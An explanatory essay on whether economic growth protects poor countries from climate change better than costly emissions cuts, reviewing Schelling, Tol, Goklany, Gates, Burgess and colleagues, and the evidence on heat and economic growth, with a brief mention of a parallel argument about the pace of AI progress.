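# Economic growth as protection against climate change, and the parallel argument about AI

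## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Economic growth can protect people from climate change, because a richer society can pay for cooling, hospitals, sea walls and storm warnings. Djibouti and Kuwait have similar climates, but Kuwait is much richer. *Adaptation Roadmap* (Grover-Kopec, Carleton and Greenstone, 2026) projects that by 2050 climate change will add 55 deaths a year per 100,000 people in Djibouti and 25 in Kuwait, and attributes the difference largely to Kuwait's wealth. The figures come from the Climate Impact Lab, a research group that combines climate models with economic statistics. They are the extra deaths from heat minus the avoided deaths from cold, in a world on course to be about 3°C warmer by 2100.

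In 1992 the American economist Thomas Schelling suggested that fast development might be poor countries' best defence against climate change, more promising than controlling greenhouse gas emissions. *Schelling's Conjecture on Climate and Development* (Anthoff and Tol, 2011) gave the idea its current name, Schelling's Conjecture. A parallel argument about artificial intelligence is that faster AI progress strengthens society's defences more quickly than it raises the risks from AI. If so, slowing AI down for the sake of safety could leave people less safe.

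### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Climate researchers use "mitigation" to mean cutting greenhouse gas emissions so that less warming occurs. Adaptation reduces the harm that a given amount of warming does. *The economics of climate adaptation optimism* (Burgess, Brown and colleagues, 2026) defines adaptation broadly, as any policy, investment, technology or change in behaviour that improves climate-sensitive outcomes, "regardless of intent". Roger Pielke, one of the paper's four co-authors, quotes this definition in his essay about it, also titled *The Economics of Climate Adaptation Optimism* (2026). Under this definition, a levee is adaptation, and so is a malaria clinic that a health ministry would have built in any climate. The definition matters because someone who counts only levees will find rather little adaptation in poor countries, while someone who also counts clinics will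 find a lot and credit most of it to economic development.

The IPCC's *AR6*, the sixth assessment by the United Nations' climate science panel, attributes risk to the interaction of a hazard (such as a flood or heatwave), exposure, vulnerability, and people's responses. Exposure means the people and things in the hazard's path, and vulnerability means how much harm they suffer from a given hazard.

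Tropical cyclones in Japan and the Philippines show that greater exposure does not always mean higher mortality. About 22.5 million people in Japan are exposed to cyclones, compared with 16 million in the Philippines, according to VERA Files' *Poor, ill-governed countries more disaster risk prone, says UN report* (2009). Yet mortality from a cyclone of the same size would be 17 times as high in the Philippines. Income per head at the time was $31,267 in Japan and $5,137 in the Philippines, according to PreventionWeb's *Mortality risk for tropical cyclones in two countries with similar exposure*.

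Ten storms and floods that struck both Haiti and the Dominican Republic from 2004 onwards killed 3,500 people in Haiti and 200 in its richer neighbour, according to PreventionWeb's *Disaster risk*. A gap like this can't be attributed entirely to money. The same article lists poor governance, rapid population growth and crumbling buildings among the causes of disaster risk in developing countries. Poor countries tend to have all of these at once, so it is hard to say how much an extra thousand dollars per person would help on its own.

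Adaptive capacity is the money, knowledge and institutions that a society can use to reduce harm. The glossary in IPCC's *AR6 WGIII Annex I* defines it more broadly as the ability to adjust to potential damage, take advantage of opportunities or respond to consequences. Electricity is one example, because a household needs it to run an air conditioner. In the energy volume of the *Adaptation Roadmap* series, Grover-Kopec, Rode and colleagues (2026) find that many of the regions that climate change hits hardest also lack the energy to adapt.

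Capacity to adapt has limits. IPCC's *AR6 SYR Annex I* distinguishes hard limits, where no action would avoid intolerable risk, from soft limits, where options may exist but people cannot get them at present. More income should help with soft limits, but it is much less clear what it could do about hard ones. Even well short of any limit, adaptation tends to be partial. *Climate Adaptation* (Kala, Balboni and Zou, 2026), a review of evidence from developing countries, concludes that households, farmers and firms take many protective measures, but that these seldom remove the harm completely.

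Tol (2003), in *Emission Abatement Versus Development as Strategies to Reduce Vulnerability to Climate Change*, gives two reasons why poverty makes a country vulnerable. A larger share of a poor country's economy, especially farming, depends directly on the weather, and the country has fewer means to protect itself. Tol calls the first reason exposure and treats it as part of vulnerability. He notes that global studies of climate impacts confirm the pattern, but one may wonder how much of that is "assumption" and how much is "result".

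An outcome can improve while vulnerability to climate change stays the same or gets worse. *Economic development is key to addressing climate change* (2026), by Matthew Burgess and co-authors, splits the trend in an outcome such as crop yields into a climate effect (sensitivity to climate times the rate of climate change), a development effect (sensitivity to affluence times the growth of income per head) and everything else. Brazil's cereal yields have more than tripled in fifty years, but other economists whose work the paper discusses estimate that the loss of soy and maize yield from one extra degree rose over the same period. Burgess and his co-authors can count the change that tripled the yields as adaptation because the outcome improved. It isn't adaptation in the narrower sense of less harm from the same warming, and Brazilian farming may have become more vulnerable. Both descriptions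 are accurate, so people using different senses of "adaptation" can easily talk past each other.

### Three claims that people run together

The most modest claim is that richer societies suffer less from the same warming. Djibouti and Kuwait illustrate this, as do the Climate Impact Lab's projections for the whole world. Grover-Kopec and colleagues project 10.7 extra deaths per 100,000 people by 2050 if incomes don't grow, and 1.4 with the growth they expect.

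A stronger claim is that a dollar spent on growth prevents more climate harm than a dollar spent on emissions cuts. The modest claim does not imply this. Suppose that a heatwave of a certain strength kills 100 people in a poor country and would kill 60 if incomes there doubled. Being richer would make this country safer, so the modest claim is true there. Suppose also that $100 million spent on growth would raise incomes a little and prevent two heat deaths over the coming decades, while the same sum spent on emissions cuts would prevent five. The stronger claim is then false. If growth prevented five deaths and emissions cuts prevented two, both claims would be true, although the heatwave figures would be the same. In Tol's calculations for Latin America, development does reduce vulnerability, but a dollar spent on it avoids only 5 to 8 cents of climate damage, less than a dollar spent on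 sufficiently cheap emissions cuts.

People often move from claiming that prosperity is a defence against climate change to claiming that it is the best one. In a 2025 memo, Bill Gates called health and prosperity the best defence, citing the Climate Impact Lab's research on projected deaths, according to PBS's *Bill Gates calls for climate fight to shift focus from curbing emissions*. Such projections are good support for the first claim, but the second requires comparing how much climate harm prosperity and its alternatives prevent per dollar. That comparison leaves out growth's other benefits, such as food and schooling, so a person could accept that emissions cuts prevent more climate harm per dollar and still prefer to spend the dollar on development.

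The third claim is that costly emissions cuts can raise vulnerability by slowing the growth that would have reduced it. The cuts would then be worse than a second-best use of money, because they could leave people with more climate harm than if nobody had made them. Pielke writes that if damage and death rates from climate hazards fall by 0.5 per cent for every 1 per cent rise in income per head, there could be many scenarios in which costly cuts do more harm through lost development than good through lower emissions. On that assumption, a policy that left incomes 4 per cent lower would raise death rates by about 2 per cent, and it would have to reduce warming enough to offset that increase.

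The word "costly" limits the claim. Burgess exempts cheap renewables and efficiency improvements, which bring immediate economic benefits, and wants governments to pursue them at full speed. Costs that start in one country can also harm another. Tol describes an earlier malaria model, which he built with Hadi Dowlatabadi, in which ambitious emissions cuts by rich countries slow growth in poor countries enough to increase malaria.

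### The income elasticity of climate damage

Economists have a single number for how damage responds to income. Write D for the damage from climate change in some region and year, and y for income there. Let income rise slightly while the climate stays the same. The income elasticity of climate damage is then

(change in D / D) divided by (change in y / y)

or, in words, the percentage change in damage for each 1 per cent rise in income. To see what different values mean, take a region with an income of $1,000 and climate damage of $100, which is 10 per cent of income, and let its income grow by a tenth, to $1,100.

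| Elasticity | Damage after growth | Share of income | What growth does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0 (here −0.5) | $95 | 8.6% | Reduces damage outright |
| From 0 to 1 (here 0.5) | $105 | 9.5% | Damage grows in dollars but shrinks as a share of income |
| Exactly 1 | $110 | 10% | Damage keeps pace with income |
| Above 1 (here 1.5) | $115 | 10.5% | Damage takes a growing share of income |

At exactly 0, damage stays at $100 however rich the region becomes, and its share still falls. For Anthoff and Tol Schelling's conjecture may hold where the elasticity is negative. They say "may" with good reason, since the number gives the direction in which growth pushes damage and leaves out what the growth costs. Between 0 and 1 growth makes climate damage larger in dollars but easier to bear, which many people would also call protection. Above 1 they compare the damage to a luxury good, something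 people care about more the wealthier they get. (All this is for regions that warming harms. Where it brings a net benefit the signs reverse, and a positive elasticity means that the benefit grows with income.)

Damage can rise with income even if the rich are better protected, partly because economists measure damage in money, and richer people put a higher money value on health and on the survival of species. Deaths can therefore fall while the dollar value of the damage rises. Pielke's 0.5 per cent also has different implications for deaths and money losses. For deaths, it amounts to an elasticity of −0.5. But a damage "rate" usually means losses as a share of GDP, and if that share falls by 0.5 per cent when income rises by 1 per cent, total dollar losses rise by about 0.5 per cent. The same assumption therefore puts deaths in the table's top row and money losses in the row below.

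### Models, the social cost of carbon and discounting

Most attempts to compare growth with emissions cuts use an integrated assessment model, a computer model that links the economy and the climate. The modeller supplies a scenario for population and economic growth. The model then calculates the resulting emissions, the concentration of greenhouse gases in the air, the temperature, and finally the damage from warming, converted into money.

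For this question, models differ most in the last step. In DICE, an influential model by the economist William Nordhaus, damage is a percentage of GDP that depends only on temperature. Its elasticity is therefore 1 by assumption, so it can't be used to test whether growth protects. FUND, by Richard Tol and colleagues, calculates damage separately for malaria, farming, water, coasts and other categories, each with its own response to income, so the overall elasticity varies by region and decade. This detail requires many assumptions about the far future. Tol ran his version to 2200 and warned readers not to rely on anything after 2100.

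A model of this kind also gives the social cost of carbon, which is the present value of the damage done by one more tonne of emissions. Modellers run it twice, the second time with a little extra carbon dioxide, and add up the difference in damage over all later years. The Biden administration's figure, which Burgess cites, was $190 per tonne of carbon dioxide. Older papers often give the cost per tonne of carbon instead. One tonne of carbon makes 3.67 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so $190 is about $700 per tonne of carbon.

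With this number, growth and emissions cuts can be compared by arithmetic. If cutting a tonne of carbon dioxide costs $50 and the tonne would have done $190 of damage, a dollar spent on cuts prevents $3.80 of damage, and a dollar spent on development has to do more good than that to be the better use of the money. Tol's 2003 paper used a worldwide figure of only $3.80 per tonne of carbon at one of its discount rates, or roughly $1 per tonne of carbon dioxide. On that figure, a dollar spent on cuts prevents only 2 cents of damage, so development has to do very little good to be the better use. (The dollars are of different years, but inflation explains very little of the gap.) The number also depends on whose damage is counted, because a poor country that counts only harm to itself will get a smaller number than one that counts harm to the world.

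Discounting is one reason such figures vary so widely. Avoiding a tonne of carbon dioxide emissions today prevents damage over many decades, so a modeller has to decide what distant damage is worth now. The pure rate of time preference is the yearly rate at which a model discounts future welfare only because it comes later. At a rate of zero, $100 of damage in fifty years counts as $100. At 1 per cent it counts as about $61, and at 3 per cent as about $23. Many models discount the future further because people are expected to be richer then and to miss a dollar less, so an optimistic growth forecast by itself makes emissions cuts look less urgent.

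Development also takes time to pay off, so a high discount rate does not necessarily favour it. In Tol's calculation for Africa, a dollar invested in development avoids $3.08 of climate damage when the pure rate of time preference is zero, $1.75 at 1 per cent and 63 cents at 3 per cent.

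## The case for putting economic growth first

### Schelling's argument

Schelling wrote of developing countries, "Their best defense against climate change will be their own continued development." The sentence comes from an early 1990s encyclopedia article on the greenhouse effect, now on the economics website Econlib. He thought that for several decades these countries should not make sacrifices to limit their emissions. His other writings on the subject include *Some economics of global warming* (1992) and *The cost of combatting greenhouse warming* (1997).

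In much of the developing world at that time, 30 per cent or more of the population lived off farming, and Schelling expected them to become less vulnerable to climate change as they moved into other work. In the United States, farming and forestry made up less than 3 per cent of output. Losing a third of that would reduce total output by about 1 per cent, so he reckoned that Americans would reach in 2051 the income they might otherwise have reached in 2050. This estimate values food at its current price, which would rise if there were much less of it. Schelling also asked readers to imagine that all the climate change forecast for the years up to 2080 had already happened, between 1900 and his own day. An elderly couple who had farmed the same land all their lives would probably say that tractors and electricity had changed their lives far more.

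In a lecture at the research institute RFF after he won the 2005 Nobel Prize, Schelling used malaria as his example. Singapore and Malaysia were equally developed when they separated in the 1960s, he said, and Singapore was "essentially a mosquito swamp". Singapore then grew rich, and malaria there became limited to cases that travellers brought in and doctors quickly dealt with, while the disease remained widespread in Malaysia. If Malaysia caught up economically, it could bring malaria under control and worry less about a warmer climate. But Singapore is a city, and malaria might be harder to get rid of in a larger country with forests and remote villages, even at the same income.

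In a separate argument about rich countries, Schelling put the cost of worthwhile emissions cuts at about 2 per cent of national output for ever, which for the United States alone was over $100 billion a year. If rich countries were ready to spend $200 billion a year on cuts to benefit people in developing countries fifty years or more later, he wrote, developing countries would probably "clamor, understandably" to have the money at once for their own development.

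Schelling (1995), in *Intergenerational discounting*, treats emissions cuts as a redistribution of income. Rich countries would bear the costs for about the first fifty years, and most of the benefits would go to the descendants of people who are now poor. He expected those descendants to be much better off than their ancestors, though probably not as well off as people in rich countries already were. Schelling (2000) concludes that emissions cuts are a foreign aid programme and should compete with more direct aid, which can reach the very poor now.

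Suppose a taxpayer in a rich country who earns $40,000 can either give a dollar to a poor farmer abroad who earns $1,000 or spend it on emissions cuts that benefit the farmer's great-grandchild, who will earn $10,000. Economists often assume that the benefit of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the recipient's income, which makes a dollar worth ten times as much to the farmer as to the great-grandchild. A dollar spent on emissions cuts must then bring the great-grandchild more than $10 of benefit to do more good than giving it to the farmer. If growth is slower than expected and the great-grandchild earns only $2,000, that threshold falls to $2. The case for helping today's poor first therefore depends on the accuracy of the growth forecast.

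The argument holds even if people who live later matter just as much as people alive today. Schelling thought the pure rate of time preference was irrelevant here, because impatience is about postponing one's own consumption, while emissions cuts benefit somebody else. The argument also doesn't favour doing nothing. In the example, a dollar does four times as much good for the great-grandchild as for the taxpayer, so even emissions cuts that do less good than direct aid might be worth making if the aid is never given.

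Rich countries may not spend the money saved by cutting emissions less on helping the poor. In *The neglected contributions of Thomas C. Schelling to the economics of climate change*, Tol (2026) pairs the Conjecture with the "Paradox" that people in rich countries care about the descendants of people they do not care about. If they are indifferent to today's poor, they may keep the money at home. Tol adds that economists largely ignored Schelling's framing and followed Nordhaus, who treated carbon as an externality, a cost that emitters impose on others without paying for it.

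Schelling also gave reasons for rich countries to act. Warming might damage the natural environment in ways that nobody knew how to value, and ocean currents might shift suddenly. Climate models projected gradual change, but he warned that nobody had put anything into them that would produce a drastic change.

### Richer and warmer, or poorer and cooler

Schelling compared two uses of money, whereas Indur Goklany, an American policy analyst, asked in *What to Do about Climate Change* (2008) whether people would be better off in a richer but warmer world than in a poorer but cooler one. He used four scenarios that the IPCC had published in 2000 and a British-sponsored assessment of how many people in each would face hunger, water shortage, coastal flooding and malaria in 2085.

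The table gives his figures for three of these threats, with warming included. Incomes are for developing countries in 2100, in 1990 dollars, and water shortage means less than 1,000 cubic metres per person per year.

| Scenario | Warming by 2085 | Income per head | Population in 2085 | Hungry | Short of water | Flooded in an average year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1FI | 4.0°C | $66,500 | 7.9 billion | 133 million | 1,667 million | 11–45 million |
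| A2 | 3.3°C | $11,000 | 14.2 billion | 739–758 million | 5,966–8,066 million | 80–351 million |
| B2 | 2.4°C | $18,000 | 10.2 billion | 222–238 million | 3,593–4,634 million | 32–101 million |
| B1 | 2.1°C | $40,200 | 7.9 billion | 100 million | 2,225 million | 5–39 million |

The warmest world is also the richest, and it comes out far better than A2 and B2. It also improves greatly on 1990, when about 800 to 870 million people were at risk of hunger. Goklany then tested whether climate damage could cancel the warmest world's advantage in income. The *Stern Review*, a 2006 British government report, had suggested that losses could reach 35.2 per cent of income by 2200 in a bad case. For the sake of argument, he applied this loss to 2100. It would reduce the warmest world's income from $66,500 to about $43,100, which is still more than the coolest world's $40,200 with no climate damage.

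For malaria he used an older scenario, in which climate change accounts for at most 3.5 per cent of the people at risk in 2085. He also cited an analysis in which malaria practically disappears once a country's income per head reaches $3,100. Even in A2, average income in developing countries is well above that in 2100. He roughly converted these numbers into deaths and estimated that stopping climate change at its 1990 level would reduce deaths from hunger, malaria and coastal flooding in 2085 by 10.3 per cent in the warmest world and by 3.6 per cent in B2.

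The most important comparison is between A1FI and B1, because they have the same population. B1 is nearly 2°C cooler and much poorer, yet it has fewer hungry people and slightly fewer flood victims. The richer world does better only on water. Goklany replies that the assessment underrates rich societies, partly because it assumes people in 2085 will have only the technology of the early 2000s. He may be right, but then A1FI's advantage comes from his correction, not from the published numbers.

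A larger difficulty is that climate policy can't be used to choose between these scenarios. All four leave it out, and they differ in population, technology and growth as well as energy use. The $26,300 income gap between A1FI and B1 therefore doesn't measure the cost of avoiding 2°C of warming. Warming and wealth don't always go together either, since A2 is warm and poor while B1 is cool and fairly rich. The table supports the modest claim that a society's wealth and size can matter more to its welfare than two degrees of warming, but it is a poor guide to how much emissions cuts would reduce growth.

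The list of threats also omits deaths from heat, and Goklany excluded the melting of the great ice sheets because he considered it unlikely in this century.

His own recommendation is narrower than "growth first". He wanted governments to spend money directly on malaria control, hunger and coastal protection, and estimated that this would reduce deaths from malaria, hunger and coastal flooding by 50 to 75 per cent at a fraction of the cost of emissions cuts. He expected economies to grow faster as people became healthier, so much of the protection would come before the growth.

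In *The Skeptical Environmentalist*, Bjorn Lomborg drew a similar optimism from long-run trends. The economist Matthew Kahn admired the book when he was young but wanted more on how progress happens. He offers an explanation in *Climate Change Adaptation Optimism*, his account of the 2026 preprint he wrote with Burgess, Brown and Pielke. If one person in a thousand is trying to solve a problem of heat, flooding or drought, about 8.5 million people are looking for solutions. Only a few need to succeed, because markets spread inventions such as a better air conditioner to people who could never have designed one. Growth adds more educated people to the search and more customers who can pay for the results. In Kahn's account, this depends on property rights, open trade, schooling and some advance idea of the risks, so his argument supports certain institutions as much as higher income.

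### Gates, the World Bank and the best use of aid

Bill Gates brought the argument to a wide audience in October 2025 with his memo *Three tough truths about climate* (Gates, 2025), published shortly before COP30, the United Nations climate summit in Brazil. According to the newspaper Dawn, two of these "truths" are that climate change will not end civilisation and that temperature is not the best measure of progress. Gates sums up the third, about health and prosperity, as "development is adaptation". The Climate Impact Lab found that expected growth in poor countries more than halves projected climate deaths, and Gates infers that faster growth would save even more people.

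Much of the memo is about a shrinking aid budget. Gavi, the fund that buys vaccines for poor countries, will have 25 per cent less money over the next five years than over the past five. Since 2000 it has spent $22 billion and, by Gates's account, prevented 19 million deaths, which comes to about $1,160 per life. Gates wants climate projects judged by the same measure. He also compares the roughly 500,000 people killed by heat each year with the 8 million who die of health problems linked to poverty, such as malaria, tuberculosis and complications of childbirth. The Gavi figure is more useful for deciding where to spend the next dollar, because the size of a problem doesn't show how much it would cost to reduce it.

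Gates mostly wants to fund health care and better farming. Kenyan farmers who planted a maize variety bred for hotter, drier seasons harvested 66 per cent more, and about 40 million Indian farmers received a text message warning them that the monsoon would arrive early and then pause. These measures should raise incomes, but donors can fund them even in a country whose economy is hardly growing. Like Goklany's recommendations, they are a stronger argument for well-chosen development spending than for growth in general.

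As an example of a climate policy that hurt the poor, Gates writes that the government of a low-income country banned synthetic fertiliser to cut emissions, and harvests collapsed. Trellis, a news site on business and sustainability, identifies the country as Sri Lanka and says the government imposed the ban to promote organic farming and dropped it after eight months. The harm was real, but if Trellis is right about the motive, the case is weak evidence about emissions policy. Gates's second example is more relevant. Shareholders in rich countries pressed development banks to stop lending for fossil fuel projects, which Gates says had almost no effect on global emissions but made it harder for poor countries to finance reliable electricity.

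Gates still wants the world to cut emissions. He calls every tenth of a degree of avoided warming "hugely beneficial", and his first request to the summit was to bring the "Green Premium" down to zero. The premium is the extra cost of doing something cleanly, such as making steel without emissions. Once it is gone, a poor country can cut emissions without giving up any growth.

Indermit Gill, the World Bank's chief economist, makes a similar case in the bank's *Economic development is the surest path to climate resilience*. He writes that natural disasters have struck rich and poor countries at about the same rate since 1960, but that a disaster can kill six times as many people in a poorer country. Part of this difference is due to money. Only 2.3 per cent of households in Bangladesh own an air conditioner. In Bangladesh, Colombia, Kenya and Vietnam, more than two-thirds of households could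 not cover three months of basic needs by using their savings or selling what they own.

According to Gill, Bank analysis suggests that a 10 per cent rise in income per head can reduce the number of people most vulnerable to climate shocks by 100 million. At 2 per cent annual growth, that rise would take about five years. If the Bank counts people as vulnerable partly because they are poor, some of the reduction follows from the definition. Gill does not think income is enough, so his strategy adds information, insurance, infrastructure and direct help for the poorest households. Sub-Saharan Africa has 1.6 weather stations per million people, compared with 217 in the United States, and a government could start to close that gap well before its citizens were rich. Gill also wants countries to limit rising temperatures wherever they can, and he does not compare a dollar of growth with a dollar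 of emissions cuts.

### How Burgess and his co-authors separate growth from climate

The preprint by Burgess, Brown, Kahn and Pielke gives the argument a mathematical form. Written as an equation, the split that *Economic development is key to addressing climate change* makes between a climate effect, a development effect and everything else is

trend in the outcome = (sensitivity to climate × rate of climate change) + (sensitivity to affluence × growth of income per head) + everything else

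In a made-up example, each degree of warming lowers a country's crop yields by 5 per cent, and the country warms by 0.025°C a year, so the climate effect is a loss of about 0.13 per cent a year. Each 1 per cent of extra income raises yields by 0.5 per cent, and income grows by 2 per cent a year, so the development effect is a gain of 1 per cent a year, eight times the loss. The example shows why the four economists are unmoved by the finding of Marshall Burke and colleagues that most sensitivities to climate are not falling. Even if the sensitivity doubled to 10 per cent per degree, yields would still rise by about 0.75 per cent a year.

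Supporters of putting growth first use the world's cereal harvest as their worked example. In *Will Climate Change Really Take Away Our Breakfast?*, Teixeira and Trembath of the Breakthrough Institute, an environmental research group, extended the growth in yields since 1961 in a straight line, which would take the average from just over 4 tonnes per hectare in 2023 to just under 8 in 2098. They then subtracted the losses that Andrew Hultgren and colleagues project from climate change, which are 5.9 per cent under moderate emissions and 15.6 per cent under very high emissions, a scenario that Teixeira and Trembath regard as very unlikely. If the 2023 yield is set at 100, their percentages imply the following.

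| | Moderate emissions | Very high emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Yield in 2023 | 100 | 100 |
| Gain if the past trend continues | +83 | +83 |
| Loss from warming | −11 | −29 |
| Yield in 2098 | 172 | 154 |

On these figures, the gain is three to eight times the loss. This margin is large but smaller than the "order of magnitude or more" that Burgess says is often the case. Carbon Brief, a climate news site, reports a bigger loss from the same study of 11.2 per cent in 2098 under moderate emissions, after accounting for adaptation and income growth. The gain would then be about four times the loss.

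The range around these averages is very wide. Under very high emissions, Hultgren's simulations run from a loss of 45.7 per cent (only one in twenty is worse) to a gain of 41 per cent. A 45.7 per cent loss would leave yields in 2098 roughly where they were in 2023. Teixeira and Trembath consider the projections too pessimistic because the simulations allow farmers only existing technology and leave out changes in what people plant and where. They add that most studies find that such changes, together with trade, reduce welfare losses by around 55 per cent.

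The label on the second row of the table also matters, because Teixeira and Trembath extrapolated the trend in yields as a whole, which includes everything that happened to farming after 1961. In the formula, that trend belongs partly to "sensitivity to affluence times growth" and partly to "everything else", since plant breeders in one country can raise yields in another whose income has barely moved. The cereal case shows convincingly that other forces have outweighed climate change, but it does not show how much of the gain poor countries would lose if their own growth slowed a little. Being rich may not protect harvests much, either. The Climate Impact Lab, summarising the same study, projects the greatest losses in rich breadbaskets with moderate climates, where farmers have had little experience with heat.

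Burgess also criticizes the usual method of studying climate damage, which compares a warming world with an imaginary one that has the same economic growth but no further warming. He objects that growth causes both the emissions and the better harvests, so it makes no sense to remove one and keep the other. How far he is right depends on the cost of clean energy. If ending emissions would wreck the economy, the imaginary world is impossible and the comparison is misleading. But if clean energy is as cheap as fossil fuel, a government might aim for exactly that world.

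He has a similar worry about the social cost of carbon. By his estimate, a tax at the Biden administration's figure of $190 a tonne would make oil over twice as expensive and coal over four times as expensive. He also believes that cheap energy and food have wide benefits that are not included in the figure. But a government could return the revenue to households, so the loss to the economy would be smaller than the price rise.

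Much of the preprint's case is that adaptation brings benefits sooner and closer to home than cutting emissions does. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, Louisiana could have eliminated all its emissions and still faced practically the same hurricanes over the following years. It improved its levees and warning systems instead, which lessened the damage from Hurricane Ida in 2021. Local politicians have a strong reason to favour adaptation, because their own voters pay for it and soon benefit. But by the same reasoning, no state or country would have to cut its emissions, even though their combined emissions determine the climate. Louisiana's levees were also deliberate flood protection, so they support the case for growth only to the extent that growth paid for them.

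Burgess accepts that the Earth will keep warming until emissions reach net zero (when people add no more greenhouse gas to the air than they remove), and he wants countries to keep working towards that. He also favours large research budgets for clean technology. Pielke writes that the two approaches should not be framed as a trade-off. The dispute is over emissions cuts that make people poorer in the near term.

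### When a costly emissions cut breaks even

Pielke's suggestion that harm might fall by 0.5 per cent for every 1 per cent rise in income makes it possible to say how much a costly cut must achieve. Imagine a policy that lowers a poor country's growth in income per head from 2.0 to 1.9 per cent a year for 30 years. Income in year 30, as a share of what it would have been, is

(1.019 / 1.020)^30 ≈ 0.971

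or about 3 per cent lower. With an elasticity of −0.5, the death rate from a given set of storms, floods and heatwaves is then

0.971^(−0.5) ≈ 1.015

times what it would have been, or 1.5 per cent higher. To leave people no worse off in year 30, the policy has to make the hazards themselves about 1.5 per cent milder by then. The income gap opens slowly, so the average rise in deaths over the whole period is only about half as large, and a policy that reduced the hazard by about three-quarters of a per cent on average would break even over the 30 years.

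How hard that is depends on how much of the hazard comes from warming. Storms and floods killed people long before the climate warmed, and Pielke's 0.5 per cent refers to death rates from all of them. Suppose that 2°C of warming makes a country's weather 10 per cent more dangerous than it would otherwise be. Making the weather 1.5 per cent less dangerous overall then means removing about a sixth of that added danger, which takes roughly 0.3°C less warming within 30 years. If warming has instead doubled the danger, as it might for extreme heat, 0.06°C less is enough. A small country acting alone fails the test either way, because its own emissions hardly affect its weather, but many countries acting together might pass it.

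The calculation also stops at year 30, which is its most serious omission. Emissions cuts have most of their effect later, as the avoided carbon dioxide adds up. Suppose growth returns to 2 per cent after year 30, so that income stays 3 per cent below its old path and deaths from a given hazard stay 1.5 per cent higher. Suppose also that the policy makes the hazard milder by a further 0.03 per cent each year. In year 30 the hazard is 0.9 per cent milder and the policy is still doing net harm. The two effects balance in year 50, and by year 100 the hazard is 3 per cent milder, twice what is needed to offset the extra deaths. If we add up the yearly percentages without discounting, the later gains make up for the earlier losses a little after year 80, so someone who looked only at the first 30 years would reject a policy that does net good over a century.

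People alive in the first decades would still have borne the loss. Schelling's question was about helping the poor at the expense of their richer descendants, but this policy does the reverse by taking from the earlier, poorer group.

Two of the inputs are assumptions. Pielke's 0.5 per cent is hypothetical, and a policy that relies on cheap solar power may slow growth by less than 0.1 points, or not at all. The cost may also fall on a rich country while a poor one gets the milder weather, in which case the poor country gains from the first year unless the slowdown spreads to it through trade. A smooth percentage also does not account for the abrupt changes that worried Schelling. Burgess himself says that adaptation does not reduce the chance of crossing a climate tipping point this century, so higher incomes are no substitute for lower emissions in guarding against that danger.

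## The case for cutting emissions while poor countries grow

Economists who want faster emissions cuts do not usually want poor countries to stop growing. In *Climate change, development, poverty and economics* (2016), Fankhauser and Nicholas Stern, who had earlier led the *Stern Review*, reject both an end to growth as a response to climate change and Schelling's idea that ordinary development is the best protection. Richer people demand more protection from the weather, which lowers their risk, but development also brings other changes that can raise or lower it. Workers who leave farms for cities, for example, may escape drought but face floods, because many growing cities have spread onto flood plains.

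The two economists therefore want finance and planning ministries to consider the future climate when deciding where to build roads and housing. This is a fair correction to Schelling, but it isn't yet an argument for cutting emissions, because a supporter of growth can accept it and ask for better town planning. The case for cuts depends on four further claims: that warming slows growth itself, that later wealth cannot undo some of the harm, that clean energy has become cheap, and that the growth in the forecasts may never reach the poorest countries.

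### Two ways that heat can make a country poorer

Schelling took growth more or less as given and asked what it would do to climate damage. Warming could also affect growth, in one of two ways. Under a level effect, a hot year lowers output, for instance by spoiling the harvest, and output recovers when the heat passes. If the climate stays hot, output stays lower by a similar percentage but keeps growing at the old rate. Under a growth effect, heat slows growth itself, perhaps because firms invest less. The country never makes up the lost growth, and if the climate stays hot, it falls further behind each year.

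In DICE, Nordhaus's model, warming has a level effect. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) reports that 3°C of warming costs 3.12 per cent of GDP in the model's 2023 version. The paper also tests an alternative in which the same warming lowers the world's yearly growth by about 0.6 percentage points. The table applies both effects, with the first rounded to 3 per cent, to an income of $1,000 that would otherwise grow by 2 per cent a year. For simplicity, all the warming arrives at the start.

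| | No damage | Level effect: 3% loss | Growth effect: 1.4% growth instead of 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 10 years | $1,219 | $1,182 | $1,149 |
| After 50 years | $2,692 | $2,611 | $2,004 |
| After 100 years | $7,245 | $7,027 | $4,016 |

With a level effect, the loss amounts to a year or two of growth, which *The possibility and plausibility of large macroeconomic impacts from climate change* calls "hardly an economic catastrophe". The loss from a growth effect becomes larger than that in the sixth year and reaches 45 per cent of income after a century, although people are still four times as rich as when they started.

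### What hot years have done to growth

Dell, Jones and Olken (2012), in *Temperature Shocks and Economic Growth*, compared each of 125 countries with itself in warmer and cooler years between 1950 and 2003, because hot and cold countries differ in much besides temperature. In poor countries (those with below-median income when their data began), growth was about 1.3 percentage points lower in a year that was 1°C warmer. Rich countries showed no reliable effect. The damage in poor countries extended well beyond farming, as heat also reduced industrial output and led to more irregular changes of national leader.

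To tell the two effects apart, the three economists looked at what happened after the hot year. Their simplest equation is

growth = usual growth + (β + γ) × this year's temperature − β × last year's temperature

where β is the effect on the level of output and γ the effect on growth. Suppose heat has only a level effect and β is −1. One hot year then lowers growth by a point, the following year raises it by a point as output recovers, and the two cancel out. If heat has only a growth effect, there is no rebound. Dell and colleagues saw little rebound. When they added up the hot year and the ten years after it, the loss was still about 1.2 points, but it fell to 0.86 points and lost its statistical significance once they included rainfall. They describe the evidence for a growth effect as "suggestive", which seems right.

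Their result supports both cutting emissions and pursuing growth. Warming slows growth in the countries that most need it, but if warming really doesn't harm rich countries, a poor country can escape the problem by becoming rich.

Burke, Hsiang and Miguel (2015), in *Global non-linear effect of temperature on economic production*, found only weak evidence that wealth protects countries from the economic effects of heat. They used data on 166 countries from 1960 to 2010 and allowed the effect of an extra degree to depend on how hot a country already was. Economic performance peaked at an average temperature of about 13°C and fell more and more steeply above it. Poor countries suffered more mainly because they were hot. The effect of temperature was nearly identical before and after 1990. However, few hot countries are rich, so the data provide limited evidence about what happens when a hot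 country grows rich.

Burke and colleagues project that, with very high emissions, world output in 2100 will be 23 per cent lower than without climate change. Average income in the poorest 40 per cent of countries would be 75 per cent lower. By their estimates, there is also a 29 per cent chance that climate change would raise world output.

Moore and Diaz (2015) included warming's effect on economic growth in their estimate of the social cost of carbon. Their figure was higher than those from the usual models, which were generally $100 a ton or less at the time, according to an article on the climate website Skeptical Science. The article also says that Marshall Burke expected his own results to raise the figure further.

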